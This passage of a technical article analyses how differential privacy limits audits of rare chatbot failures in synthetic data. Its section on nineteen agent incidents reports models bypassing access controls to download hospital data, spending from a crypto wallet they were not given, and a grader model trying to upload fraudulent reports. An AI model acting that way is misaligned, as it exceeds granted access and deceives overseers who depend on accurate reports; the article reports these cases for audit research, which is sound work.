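If harm grades run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, changing the grade of one conversation in a million from 0.97 to 0.50 produces a dataset whose 1-Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.47 millionths.

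To measure the distance between two records with several attributes, He et al. scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and take the largest difference in any one attribute. No two records can then be more than 1 apart, so W₁ cannot exceed 1.

In the example with four severity bands, the even split kept three or four severe conversations and the proportional split deleted all of them. If every record sits at the centre of its band, the even split's distance from the real data is 0.0016 and the proportional split's is 0.0026. The difference is a tenth of a point on the 0–100 scale.

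A classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives the same distance in terms of statistics:

W₁(X, Y) = maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions f of |average of f over X − average of f over Y|.

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two records never differ by more than the distance between those records. If the values can differ by up to L times the distance, the function's averages over the real and synthetic data differ by at most L × W₁. A bound on W₁ therefore limits the error in the average of every Lipschitz function, including functions auditors have not yet considered.

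### Which audit questions are Lipschitz

The average harm grade is 1-Lipschitz, so if W₁ is 0.001, the synthetic average is within 0.1 points of the real one on the 0–100 scale. The refusal rate is also 1-Lipschitz if the developer codes each conversation as 0 or 1, so with the same W₁ it would be off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Synthetic data preserve some relations between attributes nearly as accurately. To see whether grades get worse as conversations get longer, an auditor can compute the covariance of the two attributes, which uses the average of grade × length. This product differs between two records by at most twice the distance between them. At W₁ = 0.001, the covariance is off by at most about 0.004.

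The accuracy guarantee is weaker for subgroup comparisons. Suppose the developer places twenty languages at equal intervals between 0 and 1. An indicator for Spanish then goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/19, so the error can be as large as 19 times W₁. If W₁ is 0.001, the share of all conversations that are Spanish refusals could be off by 1.9 percentage points. If 5% of conversations are in Spanish, that error is equivalent to more than a third of them.

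The number of grades above 95 has no Lipschitz guarantee, because grades of 94.99 and 95.01 are close but count as 0 and 1. The worst grade in the data has no such guarantee either, because it isn't an average of any function. Moving one conversation can change the worst grade from 100 to 50 while changing W₁ by half a millionth.

### The bound for PMM

He and colleagues prove that the synthetic data from PMM satisfy

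average W₁ ≤ (2√2/n) × (σ₀Δ₋₁ + σ₁Δ₀ + … + σ_rΔ_{r−1}) + δ.

The average is over random draws of the noise. σ_j is the noise scale on level j of a tree with r rounds of splitting. Δ_j is the sum of the diameters of all the cells on level j, and Δ₋₁ and Δ₀ are both the diameter of the whole space. The last term, δ, is the diameter of the largest leaf and is unrelated to the δ in looser definitions of privacy.

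The proof turns the real data into the synthetic data in three steps and adds up the cost:

1. Add or remove records until the total matches the noisy total. Each of these records costs at most the diameter of the whole space, which gives the term with σ₀.
2. Work down the tree and shift records between the two halves of each cell until both match their corrected counts. The number of shifted records is at most the larger of the two noise values, and no record travels further than the width of the parent cell. This is why σ_j appears with the diameters from the level above.
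3. Move the records inside each leaf to their synthetic positions, which costs at most δ per unit of weight.

With the best noise scales and the recommended depth, the bound is proportional to log²(εn)/(εn) for one attribute and (εn)^(−1/d) for d ≥ 2 attributes. The second expression is the side length of each cell when a d-dimensional unit cube is divided into about εn equal cubic cells. The noise hides any detail finer than that.

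The table below gives these rates for a million records at ε = 1, omitting constants. The last column gives the number of records needed to reduce the rate to 0.01.

| Attributes (d) | Rate for a million records | Records needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | about 8,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 100 million |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10²⁰ |
| 768 | 0.98 | 10¹⁵³⁶ |

A table with a date, a language, a model version and a grade has four attributes, while many text embeddings have 768 dimensions. For such embeddings the theorem gives no useful guarantee, since W₁ can never exceed 1 anyway. Yiyun He calls the same rate "practically worthless" even when d is only a large constant.

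Including the missing constants also raises the bound for two attributes and the recommended 20 rounds from 0.001 to about 0.094. The recommended depth gives the right growth rate but not the best constant, and a tree with 14 rounds would lower the bound to about 0.018. PMM's real error is probably smaller than the bound, because the bound is calculated as if every misplaced record crossed the full width of its cell.

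### Why no private method can do much better

In *Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* (2022), Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin proved that, at a fixed ε, every ε-differentially private method has an average error of at least a constant times n^(−1/d) for some datasets. Given this lower bound, PMM has the best possible rate for two or more attributes and is within a logarithmic factor of it for one.

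Zare Moayedi and colleagues use a pure counting argument of this type. They choose about εn points in the cube, spaced roughly (εn)^(−1/d) apart, and build each dataset by placing records on a different half of the points. More than 2e^(εn) of these datasets can be selected so that any two are far apart in W₁.

Suppose a private method produced an output near the correct dataset at least half the time, whichever dataset it received. Any two of these datasets differ in at most n records, so an output's probability can change by a factor of at most e^(εn) between them. Given one dataset, the method would therefore produce an output near each of the others with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. Over more than 2e^(εn) datasets, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

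Any generator with the same guarantee, including a neural network, faces the same limit on data of this kind, which are spread across the whole cube. The argument does not depend on the generator using trees.

### What pruning costs

PrivHP saves memory by dividing only the k fullest cells on each level. Holland and colleagues bound its average error, up to constants and for d ≥ 2, by

M^(1 − 1/d)/(εn) + ‖tail_k‖₁/(M^(1/d) × n),

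where M is the memory it uses, roughly k × (log n)². The first term comes from privacy noise. For the second, list the number of records in every cell at the finest level and replace the k largest numbers with zero. The result is tail_k, and ‖tail_k‖₁ is the sum of what remains. Divided by n, this is the share of records outside the k fullest cells. The factor 1/M^(1/d) reflects the width of the coarser cells in which those records end up.

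For a million records with two attributes, ε = 1 and k = 100, M is about 19,000. If half the records lie outside the fullest cells, the second term is 0.0036. Four severe failures outside those cells add only 0.00000003 to that term, so they barely change the bound.

### Data that do not fill the cube

Attributes in real data are often correlated. If the number of messages, the number of words and the computing time all rise together, the records lie close to a curve inside a three-dimensional cube, and most cells are empty. Two papers from September 2026 show that the error then depends mainly on the dimension of the data rather than on the number of attributes.

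Zare Moayedi and colleagues say that data have packing-growth dimension k if the number of well-separated points that fit near the records, at a spacing of η, grows no faster than a constant times η^(−k). A curve has k = 1 and a surface has k = 2. If the developer knows k in advance, Pruned-PMM has an average error of at most a constant times

(d/(k − 1))^(2/k) × (εn)^(−1/k) for k ≥ 2.

For a million records near a surface in a ten-dimensional cube, with ε = 1, the error bound is about 0.01 before the constant, compared with 0.25 for PMM. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponent 1/k by applying the counting argument above to points from the surface instead of the whole cube.

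Because of the factor in front, the result does not help with embeddings. With 768 coordinates and a million records, the expression is at least 0.5 for every whole number k ≥ 2.

Developers rarely know k, so they would usually need the adaptive version, whose private choice of depth adds a term to the error bound proportional to d² × log d × (εn)^(−(d+1)/(2d)). With ten attributes, a million records and a total ε of 1 split evenly between the two stages, the term is about 0.34 if the constants are 1. It eventually becomes negligible as the data grow, but at a million records the guarantee may be no stronger than PMM's.

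Yiyun He's result for PrivTree uses covering numbers. If at most A × r^(−s) balls of radius r are needed to cover the data, for some s above 2, the error is of order (log(εn)/(εn))^(1/s). The condition has to hold only down to the radius at which the number of balls reaches about εn, because noise would hide finer structure. A small cluster at a corner of the grid can touch 2^d cells. To avoid this, He shifts the whole grid by a random amount, which the developer can publish. The bound still has a factor of d^(3/2). For 768 dimensions, s = 3 and a million records, the formula gives a value in the thousands, while the cube's diameter is only about 28 in the Euclidean distance the bound uses.

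An earlier method, from *Differentially Private Low-Dimensional Synthetic Data from High-Dimensional Datasets* (He, Strohmer and colleagues, 2023), finds the low-dimensional structure first. It adds noise to the covariance matrix, finds the d′ directions in which the data vary most, and projects all records onto them before generating synthetic ones. Learning the directions privately adds about √(d′ × d^2.5/(εn)) to the error. For records on a plane in ten dimensions, this is 0.025, so the total is well below 0.25. In 768 dimensions, it is 5.7. A few severe failures hardly affect the main directions of variation, so if they lie off the plane, the projection moves them onto it, next to ordinary conversations.

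The experiments are more encouraging than the constants. Zare Moayedi and colleagues tested both methods with ε = 1 on 30,000 points placed along a line inside cubes of increasing dimension. The adaptive version's synthetic data was closer to the original data than PMM's, and its advantage grew with the dimension. For both this test and the one on nine two-dimensional shapes, the paper reports W₁ and the computing resources used, but not how many points fall beyond a threshold, so the experiments give no evidence about severe failures.

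### What a small distance permits

Moving 1,000 records out of a million across the entire space changes W₁ by at most 0.001. A release with W₁ = 0.001 could therefore contain 1,000 conversations with the worst possible grade when the real data had none, or omit 1,000 that were real. The 99.99th-percentile grade depends on only 100 records, so it could be almost anything.

A small W₁ does give some information about tails if the auditor accepts a margin around the threshold. Let t be a grade and h the width of the margin, and define a function g that is 0 below t, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at t + h. Its slope is 1/h, so its averages over the real data X and the synthetic data Y differ by at most W₁/h. Every grade of t + h or more has g = 1, and only grades of at least t can have g above 0. Therefore

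P_Y(score ≥ t + h) ≤ average of g over Y ≤ average of g over X + W₁/h ≤ P_X(score ≥ t) + W₁/h.

The same holds with X and Y exchanged, which is the direction an auditor needs. Suppose W₁ = 0.001 and the synthetic file has no grades of 85 or above. With t = 0.85 and h = 0.1, the auditor can conclude that at most 1% of the real conversations have grades of 95 or above, which could still be up to 10,000 severe failures in a million conversations.

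A better proof would not remove this slack, because moving 10,000 real conversations from a grade of 95 to just below 85 produces a W₁ distance of only 0.001 (1% of the weight times a distance of 0.1). To rule out more than four severe failures with the same margin, W₁ would have to be 0.0000004.

As a dataset grows, the number of failures that fit within the slack can rise even though the slack shrinks as a percentage. With two attributes and a rate of (εn)^(−1/2), going from 1 million to 100 million conversations reduces the slack from 1% to 0.1%, but raises the number of possible failures from 10,000 to 100,000.

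The theorems also bound only the average of W₁ over the noise, while an auditor has a single release. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds ten times its average in at most 10% of releases. If the average is 0.001, an auditor who wants 90% confidence therefore has to allow for a distance of 0.01, which raises the slack in the example to ten percentage points.

### Narrower guarantees and pairs of columns

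The exponent is 1/d because the guarantee covers every Lipschitz statistic. Guarantees for fewer statistics can be much stronger. Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching*, estimate a chosen set of averages privately and then find a distribution that fits them. One measure of error they use is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is the W₁ distance between the real and synthetic records after both are projected onto a line, averaged over all directions of the line. This error falls as (εn)^(−(d+1)/(2d)), up to logarithmic factors and under the looser definition of privacy. For ten attributes and a million records, it is about 0.0005, compared with 0.25 for the guarantee that covers every Lipschitz statistic.

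The error for very smooth statistics can fall as 1/(εn), which is one in a million here. Neither result helps much with severe failures. The error averaged over all directions can be small while the error in the harm grade, a single direction, is larger, and a sharp threshold is not smooth. The rates also assume a fixed number of attributes, and the constants and computing time may grow quickly as that number increases.

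Auditors often need only two columns at a time, such as language and refusal. For yes/no columns, the relevant statistics are two-way marginals, each the share of records with a given pair of values in a given pair of columns. Ullman and Vadhan (2020) proved in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* that, for some constant γ > 0, no efficient differentially private algorithm can generate synthetic data that keeps every two-way marginal within γ of its true value for every dataset. "Efficient" means that both the number of records and the running time grow only polynomially with the number of columns. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

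The proof builds datasets from digitally signed messages. It encodes each message and its signature so that anyone can check the signature by looking at a few columns at a time. If synthetic records preserve the relations between columns, at least one must decode to a validly signed message. Either that message was in the original data and the algorithm has exposed a record, or it is new and the algorithm has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

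The difficulty comes entirely from requiring artificial records. A developer could instead publish a noisy table of the marginals. 100 yes/no columns form 4,950 pairs, and adding one conversation changes one count for each pair. Laplace noise of scale 4,950 is therefore enough for ε = 1. In a million conversations, that noise is about half a percentage point. An auditor can read the relation between language and refusal from such a table, but cannot run ordinary software on it that expects a list of conversations.

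PMM's speed is consistent with this result because its error becomes small only when the number of records grows exponentially with the number of columns. The hardness theorem covers datasets that grow much more slowly.

The theorem is about worst cases, and Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues identify families of questions that avoid them in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They draw a graph that connects each question to the columns it uses. The running time grows exponentially only with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. If an auditor needs only the relation between each column and a yes/no marker for severe failure, the treewidth stays at 2 or below, however many columns there are, but if the auditor needs every pair of columns, the treewidth grows with the number of columns. Hierarchical counts like those in the Census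 Bureau's TopDown algorithm are also easy cases. For continuous data, *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends the hardness results to coresets, small weighted sets of points that summarise a larger dataset.

### Logs that keep growing

These bounds all apply to a single release. A chatbot developer collects new conversations every day, so an auditor may want an updated file every month. If each of twelve monthly files covers all conversations so far, a conversation from the first month affects all twelve. Keeping the total at ε = 1 then leaves ε = 1/12 for each release, and every count gets twelve times as much noise. With two attributes, the error bound becomes about 3.5 times larger.

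The developer could instead build each file only from that month's conversations. Each conversation would then appear in only one file, so every file could use the full privacy budget. But this works only if the privacy unit is a conversation. If the unit is a user, the privacy losses still add up, because someone who returns every month contributes to all twelve files.

*A Simple Black-Box Framework for Differentially Private Continual Release on Data Streams* (2026) describes the stricter setting of continual release, in which an algorithm publishes an answer after every update and the privacy guarantee must cover the whole sequence of answers. *Online Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Vershynin and Zhu, 2024) adapts partition trees to this setting. Its tree starts with one cell and gains a level each time the number of records doubles. Each cell has its own private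 counter, which publishes a running total without using a fresh privacy budget at every step.

After t records, the average error is at most a constant times log(t) × (εt)^(−1/d) for d ≥ 2 attributes. With two attributes, a million records and ε = 1, this is about 0.014, compared with 0.001 for a single release. For one attribute, the logarithmic factors raise the bound to about 0.14, compared with 0.0002. He et al. show that some extra error is unavoidable in one dimension, where no method can achieve an error below order log(T)/T over T updates. They conjecture that their rate for higher dimensions has the best possible dependence on t.

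With two or more attributes, a new cell counts only records that arrive after it is created. A severe failure from the first week is therefore counted only in the large cells that existed then. When those cells later divide, the consistency step uses counts of more recent conversations to assign the early failure to one side or the other. Successive synthetic files may also have no records in common, so an auditor can't follow a particular synthetic failure from one release to the next.

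## What a private release can show about rare failures

A Wasserstein bound guarantees almost nothing about a handful of severe failures. An auditor could ask the developer directly how many there were, but differential privacy limits how reliably any method can reveal them. A partition tree adds more noise because it divides the privacy budget among many levels of cells. A pre-specified count, which is the noisy size of a category defined before anyone examined the data, avoids this extra noise but is still subject to the same limit.

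### The limit on every private method

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a million conversations include any dangerous answers. The auditor receives a private release, which could be a single count or a whole synthetic file, and uses a rule to decide whether to report failures. The rule's false-alarm rate α is the probability of reporting failures when there were none. Its power is the probability of reporting failures when they occurred.

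Take a dataset with no failures and add k conversations that contain one each. Each addition changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k together change it by at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy. It applies to every set of outputs, including the set that would lead the auditor to report failures, so

power ≤ e^(kε) × α.

If the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and wants a power of 80%, e^(kε) must be at least 16, so kε must be at least 2.77. The data must then contain at least 3 failures at ε = 1, or 28 at ε = 0.1. With a single failure at ε = 1, the power is at most 14%, compared with 5% for an auditor who ignores the data and raises the alarm at random 5% of the time.

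Applying the same argument in reverse, from k failures to none, shows that the power is also at most 1 − e^(−kε) × (1 − α). The table below gives the lower of the two limits for α = 5%, and the power of a simple test that adds Laplace noise to the number of failures and raises the alarm if the noisy count exceeds 2.3/ε.

| Failures | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Noisy count at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Noisy count at ε = 1 |
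|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% | 98% | 91% |
| 10 | 14% | 14% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 | 95% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

For very small numbers of failures, the noisy count reaches the limit on power, so no other private method can do better. It reaches 80% power with 4 failures at ε = 1 and 33 at ε = 0.1. The looser definition of privacy hardly helps. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, it raises the limit for three failures by about one in 100,000.

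The limit depends on how many privacy units contain a failure, not on how severe the failure is. An answer that could have killed thousands of people is as hard to detect as a rude one if each appears in one conversation. If the guarantee protects users and one user extracted 50 dangerous answers, k is 1 and the power at ε = 1 is still at most 14%.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe people in a differentially private dataset as "hidden in the crowd". A failure that occurs in only one conversation is hidden to the same degree as the person whose conversation it is. At ε = 10, an auditor could detect one such failure almost every time, but an attacker could then detect one person's conversation just as easily.

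### How much noise the tree adds

With a million records and ε = 1, a count specified in advance has noise of scale 1 and is within 3 of the true value 95% of the time. A tree with 20 rounds of splitting has 21 levels. If the developer divides the budget evenly among them, each count has noise of scale 21, and a leaf's count is within 63 of the true value 95% of the time.

PMM does better because its optimised schedule adds less noise to the leaves. He et al. make each level's noise scale inversely proportional to the square root of the total diameter of the cells one level up. With two attributes, the noise on a leaf has scale 6.1, so the leaf's count is within about 18 of the truth.

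These figures apply before the consistency step. In the evenly divided tree, least squares would reduce a leaf's typical error by about a fifth, because the counts of neighbouring and larger cells provide some information about the leaf's count. PMM's consistency step does not weight the counts by their accuracy and does not guarantee this improvement.

If an auditor names one leaf in advance, noise can cause a false alarm only there. But if the auditor searches all 1,048,576 leaves for unusual clusters, some empty leaves will have high counts by chance. With noise of scale 6.1, about 26,000 empty leaves would have counts above 18, and the largest count would typically be around 80. In the evenly divided tree, the largest would be around 280. The consistency step removes many of these spikes, because a leaf cannot end up with more records than the cell above it, but some can remain in crowded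 parts of the tree.

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across the whole search, the auditor would have to ignore every leaf with a count below about 99 in PMM's tree, or 340 in the evenly divided tree. The next table shows how many failures a category or leaf must contain for an auditor to detect them with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Count at ε = 1 | Noise scale | 95% margin | Failures needed if named in advance | Failures needed if found by searching |
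|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-specified count | 1 | ±3 | 4 | – |
| Leaf, PMM schedule | 6.1 | ±18 | 20 | 105 |
| Leaf, even split | 21 | ±63 | 68 | 359 |

Even these comparisons understate the tree's error, because severe failures rarely all fall into one leaf. Suppose the two attributes are the harm grade and the length of the conversation, and the auditor wants the number of grades above 93.75, whatever the length. No single cell matches that range, but after seven rounds of splitting, eight cells together do. PMM's schedule gives those larger cells much more noise than the leaves, so the typical error of their sum is more than 200, compared with 1.4 for a pre-specified count of the same conversations. Splitting the privacy budget evenly across levels would reduce the typical error to about 84, because the larger cells would get no more noise than the leaves.

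### Users with many conversations

User-level protection multiplies the noise in a tree by the largest number of conversations a user can contribute, as it does for a single count of conversations. With a cap of five conversations per user, a PMM leaf's margin grows from 18 to about 92. With a cap of 50, the margin is about 900, or over 3,000 in an evenly divided tree.

A pre-specified count can avoid this multiplication by counting users. Adding or removing one user changes the number of users who received at least one dangerous answer by at most 1, however many conversations that user had. The count is therefore still within 3 of the truth at ε = 1, without a cap on conversations. A user who received 50 dangerous answers counts once, so the auditor learns how many users the problem affected but not how often it happened.

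The developer can apply a similar idea to the tree by keeping one conversation per user, which brings the noise back to its original level. If the developer picks the conversation at random, a user with 50 conversations and one severe failure has a 2% chance of contributing the failure. Picking each user's worst-graded conversation always keeps it. This method is equally private because the choice depends only on that user's data. However, the synthetic file then describes users' worst experiences, so the auditor could not use it to estimate the overall refusal rate or the average grade.

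### When the count is zero

Developers often want to show that a type of failure never occurred. Without privacy noise, an auditor who sees no failures can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the conversations are a random sample and each has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in n conversations is about e^(−pn). This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures in a million conversations can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million.

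With a private count, the auditor does not know that the true number was zero. If the expected number of failures is λ = pn and ε = 1, the noisy count is zero or below with probability

½ × e^(−λ(1 − 1/e)).

The probability of a noisy count of zero or below is 5% when the expected number of failures, λ, is 3.6, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.6/n. But a dataset with no failures produces a positive noisy count half the time, and the limit is then higher. For a noisy count of 2, it is about 6.5/n. In nine out of ten releases from a dataset with no failures, the limit is at most 6/n. An auditor should therefore plan for roughly twice the usual limit, or collect twice as many conversations.

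At ε = 0.1, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 24/n even when the noisy count is zero. For a named leaf at ε = 1, the corresponding limits are about 15/n with PMM's schedule and 50/n with an even split of the privacy budget.

All these limits concern the underlying failure rate, which matters for future conversations. If the auditor only asks about the logs, chance variation between samples does not matter. In that case, if a pre-specified count at ε = 1 is zero or below, the auditor can rule out three or more failures in the logs with 95% confidence.

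### A low rate with many cases

Some rare problems affect so many people that the noise added for privacy is negligible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update these percentages.

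The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the 2025 shares to 800 million weekly users. It estimated that 560,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning.

If OpenAI released its count of 560,000 users with differential privacy at ε = 1, the noise would change the count by about three people. Releasing all three categories together would take more noise, since one user can belong to all of them, but each count would still be within nine of the true number. If OpenAI published the three counts every week for a year within a total privacy budget of ε = 1, each would be off by up to about 470 people, which is less than 0.1% of the 560,000.

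Rounding already introduces a much larger error than the added noise. A share rounded to 0.07% could be from 0.065% to 0.075%, a range of 80,000 people. Measurement errors may be larger still. OpenAI says that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, it would add 80,000 people to the count. An auditor would learn more from checking a sample of flagged conversations than from getting the count without noise.

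Breaking the figures down into smaller groups can make the noise matter again. In a language with 10,000 weekly users, a share of 0.07% is seven people. An error of three at ε = 1 could make the rate appear about 40% higher or lower than it is, and a weekly series for a year would be too noisy to use.

### Nineteen agent incidents

The other kind of rare failure consists of a few unusual events. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI's public disclosures page described 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. The earliest happened in January and the latest on October 6, with most in May or June. A month earlier, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) had covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework.

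Suppose OpenAI had instead released only private statistics, with each incident as one record. At ε = 1, a pre-specified count of incidents would probably have come out between 16 and 22. An auditor who had asked for May and June as a separate category would also have seen a cluster there, since those months had at least ten incidents. At ε = 0.1, no method with a 5% false-alarm rate could have detected the 19 incidents more than 33% of the time. In an evenly divided tree at ε = 1, a test on a single leaf would have detected them about 12% of the time, even if all 19 had fallen into that leaf.

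The details of these incidents are also more informative than the total. In one case, an internal model got around access controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In the October 6 case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Each incident is unique, so the 14% limit at ε = 1 applies to each.

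An auditor who wants to prevent the next incident needs the details of past ones. OpenAI's reports quote the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly raised the question of whether the download was ethical in the hospital case and described the money as "effectively abandoned" in the cryptocurrency case. A synthetic row with a date, a model version and a severity grade would not include this reasoning.

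These cases stayed hidden mainly for reasons other than noise. Forlini reports that all four incidents OpenAI disclosed that week happened in June, but that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. A count in July of known incidents would have missed those three even without noise. In the hospital case, the automated grader also marked some of the model's responses as correct, so a dataset that relied on its grades would have recorded some of the misconduct as success.

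### Extreme quantiles and the worst case

An auditor might ask for the worst (highest) grade in the data instead of a count of failures above a fixed grade. Adding one conversation can raise the worst grade from 0 to 100, so its sensitivity is 100. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise would have scale 100, as wide as the whole range of grades. No other method can do much better, because if the worst of a million conversations has a grade of 60, adding one with a grade of 100 changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.72.

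Less extreme quantiles are easier to estimate privately. Suppose the auditor wants the 99.99th-percentile grade, which 100 of the million conversations exceed. The developer can search for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible grades. It first releases a noisy count of grades above 50, moves up if the count is over 100 and down otherwise, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the range to about a tenth of a point. With ε = 0.1 per step, all ten counts are within about 53 of the truth with 95% confidence. The result then lies between the grade that about 150 conversations exceed and the grade that about 50 exceed, to within a tenth of a point.

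How useful that is depends on how far apart the highest grades are. If the 50th and 150th highest are 91 and 90, the auditor has a good answer. In heavy-tailed data, where the highest values are far apart, the same uncertainty about rank can cover a very wide range of values. For the grade that only ten conversations exceed, the uncertainty of 53 ranks extends past the highest grade, so the search may not find a meaningful upper limit.

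Tran, Reimherr and Slavković (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Heavy-tailed Data*, describe the same conflict in business records, where synthetic data must preserve the largest firms to be useful but also protect their privacy. They mention an earlier approach that protected isolated records by giving them less influence on the synthetic data, but lost information about the tails. Their own method estimates many quantiles privately and generates synthetic values from them. It draws each estimate at random, favouring values where the share of records below is close to the target. To save privacy budget, it estimates the quantiles in order and uses earlier estimates to restrict the range of the next.

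At the same ε, this produced more useful data than estimating each quantile separately, and the synthetic version of a US Census Bureau business database captured trends such as total employment. For data with a single attribute, however, the paper's formula adds far too little noise at the upper quantiles to achieve the stated ε. The formula uses a sensitivity of 2(1 − τ) for the quantile τ, which is 0.02 at the 99th percentile, but moving one record from above the estimate to below it changes the number of records below by 1, whatever τ is.

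### Forecasting failures from the top ten

Some auditors may care less about the failures in a log than about those that will appear when many more people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict these later failures from the prompts that came closest to causing one. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a p of 0.01%.

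The method converts each prompt's p to a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest p among a larger number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest p is 1%, the tenth-highest is 0.01%, and the others fall on the line between them. Then −log p for the highest p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the method forecasts a highest p of 10% among 10,000 prompts and 32% among 100,000.

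Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

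The method works because it uses only the most extreme prompts, which also makes it a poor fit for differential privacy. In the example above, changing the highest p from 1% to 50% raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 32% to over 99%. Removing that prompt instead lowers the forecast to about 15%. One record can therefore move the forecast across most of its range, and Laplace noise large enough to hide that record would make the forecast meaningless. Even without noise, the forecast is sensitive to the particular set of prompts, which Jones and colleagues list as a limitation.

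A synthetic file cannot replace the original prompts, since measuring p requires running the model on the exact text or calculating the probability of a particular answer. Jones and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by having a language model write the test prompts. An auditor with access to the model can do the same without user data, but the forecast then applies to those prompts, which may not match what users ask.

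If the prompts do come from users, the developer could release noisy counts of how many prompts have a p above each of several fixed levels, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The auditor could then fit the line to those counts. The counts would be stable at levels that hundreds of prompts exceed. But the straight line is an approximation that holds only in the far tail, so using less extreme prompts could bias the forecast.

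Jones and colleagues also calculate an aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. When the individual probabilities are small, this is about 1 − e^(−s), where s is the sum of those probabilities. One prompt changes s by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the developer can release s with an error of up to about 3. But when s is 3, the aggregate risk is already 95%. The private estimate can therefore show that the behaviour was almost certain to appear in a log of a given size, but it is little help in telling whether the behaviour was likely or unlikely.

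### Splitting the budget

A developer can release a synthetic file and pre-specified counts together. He et al. prove a privacy guarantee for a version of the Laplace mechanism in which each count can have its own noise scale. The total ε is the most that any one privacy unit can change the counts, with each change divided by that count's noise scale and the results added together. A developer with a privacy budget of ε = 1 for a million conversations could use half for PMM's tree and half for ten counts of severe failures.

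If the ten categories do not overlap, noise of scale 2 is enough, and each count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. If a conversation can belong to all ten, the scale rises to 20 and the 95% margin rises to 60.

The developer should therefore define categories that do not overlap. A conversation graded 99.5 would be counted three times if the categories were above 90, above 95 and above 99, but only once if they were 90 to 95, 95 to 99 and above 99. The auditor can add the counts for these separate bands to estimate the number above 90, with some extra noise. If a conversation contains several kinds of failure, the developer can count it only under the most serious, using a fixed order agreed with the auditor. The same rule works for user-level protection if the developer places each user in one category.

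| Statistic, with ε = 0.5 for each half | Noise scale | 95% margin | Failures needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten separate categories | 2 | ±6 | 7 |
| One of ten fully overlapping categories | 20 | ±60 | 65 |
| A leaf named in advance | 12.3 | ±37 | 40 |

Halving the tree's budget doubles the noise on every cell and, with two attributes, raises the bound on the tree's average error by about 40%. Overall rates and averages are usually still accurate enough to use. The synthetic file may also disagree with the separate counts. If it contains 15 conversations in a category whose separate count is 4.2, the auditor should rely on the 4.2. Even if the category matched exactly one leaf of the tree, the best weighted average of the two noisy counts would give the leaf's count a weight of less than 3%.

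These figures assume add/remove neighbours. Under replace-one, the same noise would give a total ε of up to 2.

The ten categories can name only failures that somebody thought of in advance. One of them could be "any other severe failure", which would show that something unexpected had happened if the original graders recognised it as severe, but not what those failures had in common. To find that out, the auditor would have to search the tree, where a new kind of failure would need to appear about 210 times in a single leaf to stand out reliably from the noise.

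## Experiments that repeat audits on synthetic tables

An audit finding can disappear from synthetic data for reasons other than privacy noise. Researchers who ran the same analysis on real and synthetic records found large errors even with a generous privacy budget, and sometimes with no privacy noise at all. Much of the error seems to come from relations between columns that the generator never measured. These experiments used marginal-based synthesis, neural networks, or Bayesian networks (which model each column using a few others), but none used a partition tree.

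### The same audit with different kinds of access

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two algorithms. One predicts whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia will reoffend within three years, and the other predicts whether low-income New Yorkers have public health insurance. The researchers trained each algorithm on 70% of the records and gave the rest, about 7,750 people on parole and 66,500 New Yorkers, to a simulated auditor. The auditor measured racial gaps, such as the difference in how often the algorithm predicted that Black and White people would reoffend.

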